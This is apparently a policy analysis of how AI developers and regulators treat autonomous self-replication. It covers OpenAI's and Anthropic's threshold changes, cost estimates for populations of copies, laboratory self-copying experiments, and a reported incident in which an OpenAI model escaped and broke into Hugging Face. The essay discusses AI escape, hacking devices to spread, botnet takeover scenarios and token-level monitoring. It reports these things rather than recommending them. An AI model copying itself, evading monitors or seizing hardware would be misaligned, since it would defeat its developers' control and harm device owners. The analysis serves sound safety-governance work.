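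For this risk to be plausible, there must be an identifiable path from autonomous replication to severe harm. Without advanced hacking, the copies would do that harm mostly through fraud and other crimes that take little skill. At the earlier figure of $100 per copy per day, it would take about 5.5 million copies to do $200 billion of damage in a year. Renting one GPU for each of them at $2 an hour would cost over $260 million a day, nearly six times the average daily cybercrime losses that the FBI recorded in 2024. This path is therefore hard to believe in unless the copies can also take over hardware.

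Severity depends on whether the harm compounds. A population stuck at 100,000 copies would do about $3.7 billion of damage a year at the same rate, and would take 55 years to reach a total of $200 billion. If the limit on its size keeps rising, the population could reach that total much sooner.

Replication was only partly measurable in April 2025. RepliBench scored the separate steps, and the Fudan team had tested copying onto a prepared machine. Since then, researchers have measured how often a model can break in and install a copy, and how long that takes, but they still have not measured the removal rate outside a laboratory. But the categories that OpenAI and Anthropic kept are hard to measure too. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that ruling this out took more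 subjective judgement than the company would like.

A harm is net new if the same kind of attacker could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. Worms and botnets of millions of devices already existed then, so a population of copies that only sent spam would not count as new. A worm that looks for new flaws, repairs its own code and has no human operator is more likely to count as new. The worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 did the first two in a laboratory.

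The last criterion requires that the severe harm be felt immediately, or that nothing feasible could stop it. Replication is slow at first, and for weeks a population may be small enough to remove. Later it could become impossible to remove, because nobody can recall public weights and household devices can stay infected for years. Even then, it may do only modest harm. Replication meets this criterion if the harm compounds and defenders cannot keep up, but not if the copies are only a permanent nuisance.

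OpenAI's decision in April 2025 was thus reasonable for replication as the company defined it. The definition is weaker because it leaves out hacking, which would give copies free hardware and make large-scale harm plausible. OpenAI tracks hacking separately, so the soundness of the decision depended on whether its rules for hacking would also deal with a model that hacked computers to spread.

### Why automated AI research took priority

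The companies moved their attention to AI that automates AI research. An automated researcher can produce a more capable model, whereas a copy only adds more of an ability that already exists. The researcher would also work inside a developer, with far more computing power than escaped copies could gather, so the copies should fall further behind for as long as that advantage lasts. OpenAI wrote that self-improvement could bring a "hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities". Its highest threshold is a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels, one for automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Ranking automated research as the greater danger is sensible, but the greater danger won't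 necessarily arrive first. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that nobody expects to automate frontier research, can already copy itself between machines in a laboratory.

### The cost of a false alarm and the cost of a miss

A developer who isn't sure whether a model can replicate can make two mistakes. Treating a harmless model as dangerous wastes time and money, and treating a dangerous one as harmless risks an outbreak. Let *F* be the cost of the precautions, which the developer pays in either case, and *M* the loss they would prevent if the model can in fact sustain a population of copies. If *p* is the chance that it can, the precautions are worth their cost when

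*p × M > F*, or *p > F/M*

The comparison assumes that a month's delay and extra security cost $500 million, which is an arbitrary figure. The last column of the table assumes that only one miss in 20 leads to an outbreak, because somebody must also release the model, steal it or fail to contain it.

| Harm from an outbreak | Loss | Precautions pay if *p* exceeds | The same, if one miss in 20 leads to an outbreak |
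|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies run scams for a year | $36.5 million | Never pay | Never pay |
| 100,000 copies run scams for 26 weeks | $1.8 billion | 27% | Never pay |
| Harm compounds to $200 billion | $200 billion | 0.25% | 5% |

If the harm is bounded, a developer could rationally accept the risk even if the model were quite likely to be able to replicate, but if the harm compounds, a small chance that it can replicate is enough to justify the delay. Two people who agree on every test score can therefore disagree about the threshold. The table counts only money, and a risk of mass death would lower the required chance further. The table also includes everyone's losses. A developer pays for its own delay, but other people would bear most of the damage from an outbreak, so a company that weighs only its own costs will take too few precautions.

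In 2024 and early 2025, the evidence favoured a low *p*. Models still failed at several of the necessary steps, and even Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, rarely installed a working copy in the later hacking tests. If a reviewer had put the chance of a self-sustaining population at 1%, a false alarm would have been by far the more likely mistake. It would have delayed useful products and taken staff away from biological and cyber risks, for which there was more evidence.

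The results of 2026 raise *p*. Opus 4.6 succeeded in most runs on the same easy targets, and small open-weight models produced copies that could make further copies. These results don't show that a population would survive outside a laboratory, but a reviewer who still put *p* at 1% would need a good argument that removal or the shortage of targets keeps it that low.

The spread of capable open-weight models has reduced *M* for any single developer. If anyone can already download a model that replicates, holding back an equally capable one prevents little. OpenAI's framework includes a version of this argument. It allows the company to relax its safeguards in a tracked category if it confirms that a competitor has released a comparably dangerous model without them. Relaxing them must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must remain more protective than the competitor. The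 argument doesn't apply to a frontier system that is much better at hacking than anything the public can download, because precautions could still prevent most of the loss from that system.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring in response to the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring inspects a model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. It uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

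The break-in also led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it meant to release next for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. A separate finding about the hacking ability of its upcoming model, Astra, also contributed to the delay. But precautions that had looked burdensome beforehand set work back about as much as a fairly short interruption.

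That break-in also followed from a misjudgement of ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The incident timeline shows that other tools did raise alerts. OpenAI misjudged the model's ability to hack, not to replicate, but a missed replicator would do damage in the same way, because people would leave out a safeguard they believed they didn't need.

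### The critics' case and the best defence

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's requirement for a detailed threat model. He wanted replication tracked at the top level, and wrote that a policy to "only defend against moves I can lay out in detail" was doomed, above all for autonomous replication. His point is that a replicating agent can adapt, so a developer may have good reason to expect the copies to find a crime to commit or a weakness to exploit, without knowing which it will be in their third month. Taken too far, this argument would justify precautions against any ability, but it is stronger for replication than for most because a mistake can become irreversible.

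Critics of Anthropic noticed that the purpose of its safeguards had changed. According to the main post of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the first policy dealt with "containment", which was meant to cover both a model copying out its own weights and a thief stealing them. Version 2.0 dealt only with security. Apart from a note in brackets that replication might deserve attention, it said nothing about models that escape or scheme, though by the post's account the first policy did little about them at ASL-3 either. Encryption and limits on access obstruct both a thief and a model, but a model that does a company's engineering work may already have some of the access that a thief would have to steal.

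The downgrade also shifted the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's version 2.0, the company had to make a positive case that a model was below each threshold before it could keep the lighter safeguards, as a commenter explains in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI applied a similar standard to Astra in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability and began to tighten its controls before it had a firm answer. This standard is the main protection against false negatives, because doubt leads to more safeguards. But it doesn't apply to an ability with no threshold, so if testers cannot tell whether a model can replicate, the thresholds don't require the company to act as though it can.

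The companies' best defence is that replication does most of its damage through other abilities, which their rules already cover. Copies need hacking skills to get free hardware, and advanced skills in hacking or biology to cause a sudden catastrophe. A model good enough at either already triggers safeguards. Anthropic has protected its strongest models under ASL-3 since May 2025 because of the risk from weapons, so a replication trigger would have added little to the security of their weights.

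OpenAI's hacking category also worked roughly as intended for Astra. OpenAI rated the model Critical in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive that rating, which brought stricter safeguards. This ability is mainly what would have made a worm built on Astra dangerous, and OpenAI identified the ability without a replication test.

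The category had not worked as well earlier in the summer. On 25 July, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models behind that month's attack might already have been at the Critical level. OpenAI's rules call for halting development at that level until suitable safeguards exist. If those experts were right, developers can miss an ability even in a category they track, and moving replication back into a tracked category would not guarantee that anybody noticed it in time.

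The defence also misses models that are weak hackers. To reach OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, a model must be able to attack "reasonably hardened targets" from start to finish, or automate the discovery and use of valuable flaws. The machines in the tests by Air and colleagues were not hardened, and many cheap television boxes have almost no protection. A model could be good at installing itself on such devices and still fall below the High threshold.

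*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* falls between the two camps. It calls the new research categories a good addition but raises the concern that models might undermine safeguards in ways that are hard to notice. Of the three tracked categories, only hacking requires safeguards against the model itself at the High level, and only when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company. The biology rules at that level target malicious users.

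### Amodei's botnet warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an open letter calling for slower AI development. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars and would keep growing if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

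The damage he describes would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and it would compound. His warning came less than seven months after his company dropped replication from its ASL-3 thresholds. The warning and that decision are not strictly inconsistent, because a swarm could run on a few powerful servers and control millions of devices through ordinary malware. It would need great hacking skill but would not have to install its weights on each device.

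Copies could multiply fast enough for his forecast to come true. If their number doubled every three days and nobody removed any, it could pass a billion in 90 days, but there are not enough machines to run that many. A model that needs 15 television boxes per copy would have to capture about 82 million boxes to run the 5.5 million copies in the earlier calculation, about 40 times as many devices as the Kimwolf botnet had at its peak. A swarm that used ordinary malware would avoid this limit and could do far more damage per device, for example by shutting down hospitals or payment systems.

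"The entire internet" is the least plausible part of the claim. The internet consists of many separately run networks with different equipment, and the most valuable ones have staff who would disconnect infected machines. But a botnet could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage using a small fraction of all devices, so the damage estimate could be right even without a complete takeover. The period he named runs from March to September 2027, so the forecast can't be judged yet.

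Security specialists have mostly questioned the evidence behind warnings of this kind. Anthropic's device study came out a month after the letter, and Euronews' *Anthropic warns AI will soon self-replicate and spread beyond data centres* (2026) also presented it as a warning of danger within months. Gregory Kurtzer criticised the study's easy conditions, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade blamed negligence for the Hugging Face break-in. Neither was replying directly to Amodei's letter, but both comments bear on it. If AI agents succeed mainly against machines without defences and companies that ignore alerts, ordinary security work would remove much of the danger. A botnet may therefore be smaller than Amodei expects, but one could still form because millions of owners have neglected that work for years.

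### The rules in December 2026

No known change to the companies' own rules has made replication a trigger again. In its notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 of its policy, which took effect between April and May 2026, Anthropic describes a clearer threshold for AI research, more outside review of its risk reports and a revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, but doesn't mention replication. Version 3.1 makes explicit that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if no threshold requires it, so the company could act on evidence of replication but has not promised to.

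OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. The announcement discusses monitoring, alignment and containment but not replication. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company called fully rigorous arguments of this kind an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework for them. The April 2025 classification therefore appears to remain in effect.

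The newer measures would still make an escape less likely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out containment during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protections after release. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of that month, proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people.

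The law has partly restored attention to replication. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, lists self-replication as a possible source of loss of control. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The California law counts a model evading its developer's control among those risks, but sets no separate threshold for replication.

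OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company meets both sets of rules. Its list of what may cause a loss of control resembles the European one but leaves out self-replication. The closest example is in the highest of three risk tiers, a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". A model in that tier would also outperform the most expert humans on most complex projects and escape reliable monitoring. The experiments of 2026 suggest that this threshold is too high, because much weaker models can install copies of themselves. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

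The legal definition of harm is much broader than the one in the Preparedness Framework. It covers a material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. At $100 per copy per day, 100,000 copies would do $1 billion of damage in 100 days. If a court or regulator treated the whole outbreak as one incident, a population capped at that size could count as a catastrophe in law while falling far short of OpenAI's standard.

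Both sets of rules depend on how much computing power went into training a model. The EU presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimates that training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both limits, and Qwen3.6-27B is far smaller. The European Commission can still designate a model below its limit as a systemic risk, but unless it does, the small open-weight models that have replicated in laboratories probably fall outside the strictest duties in both places.
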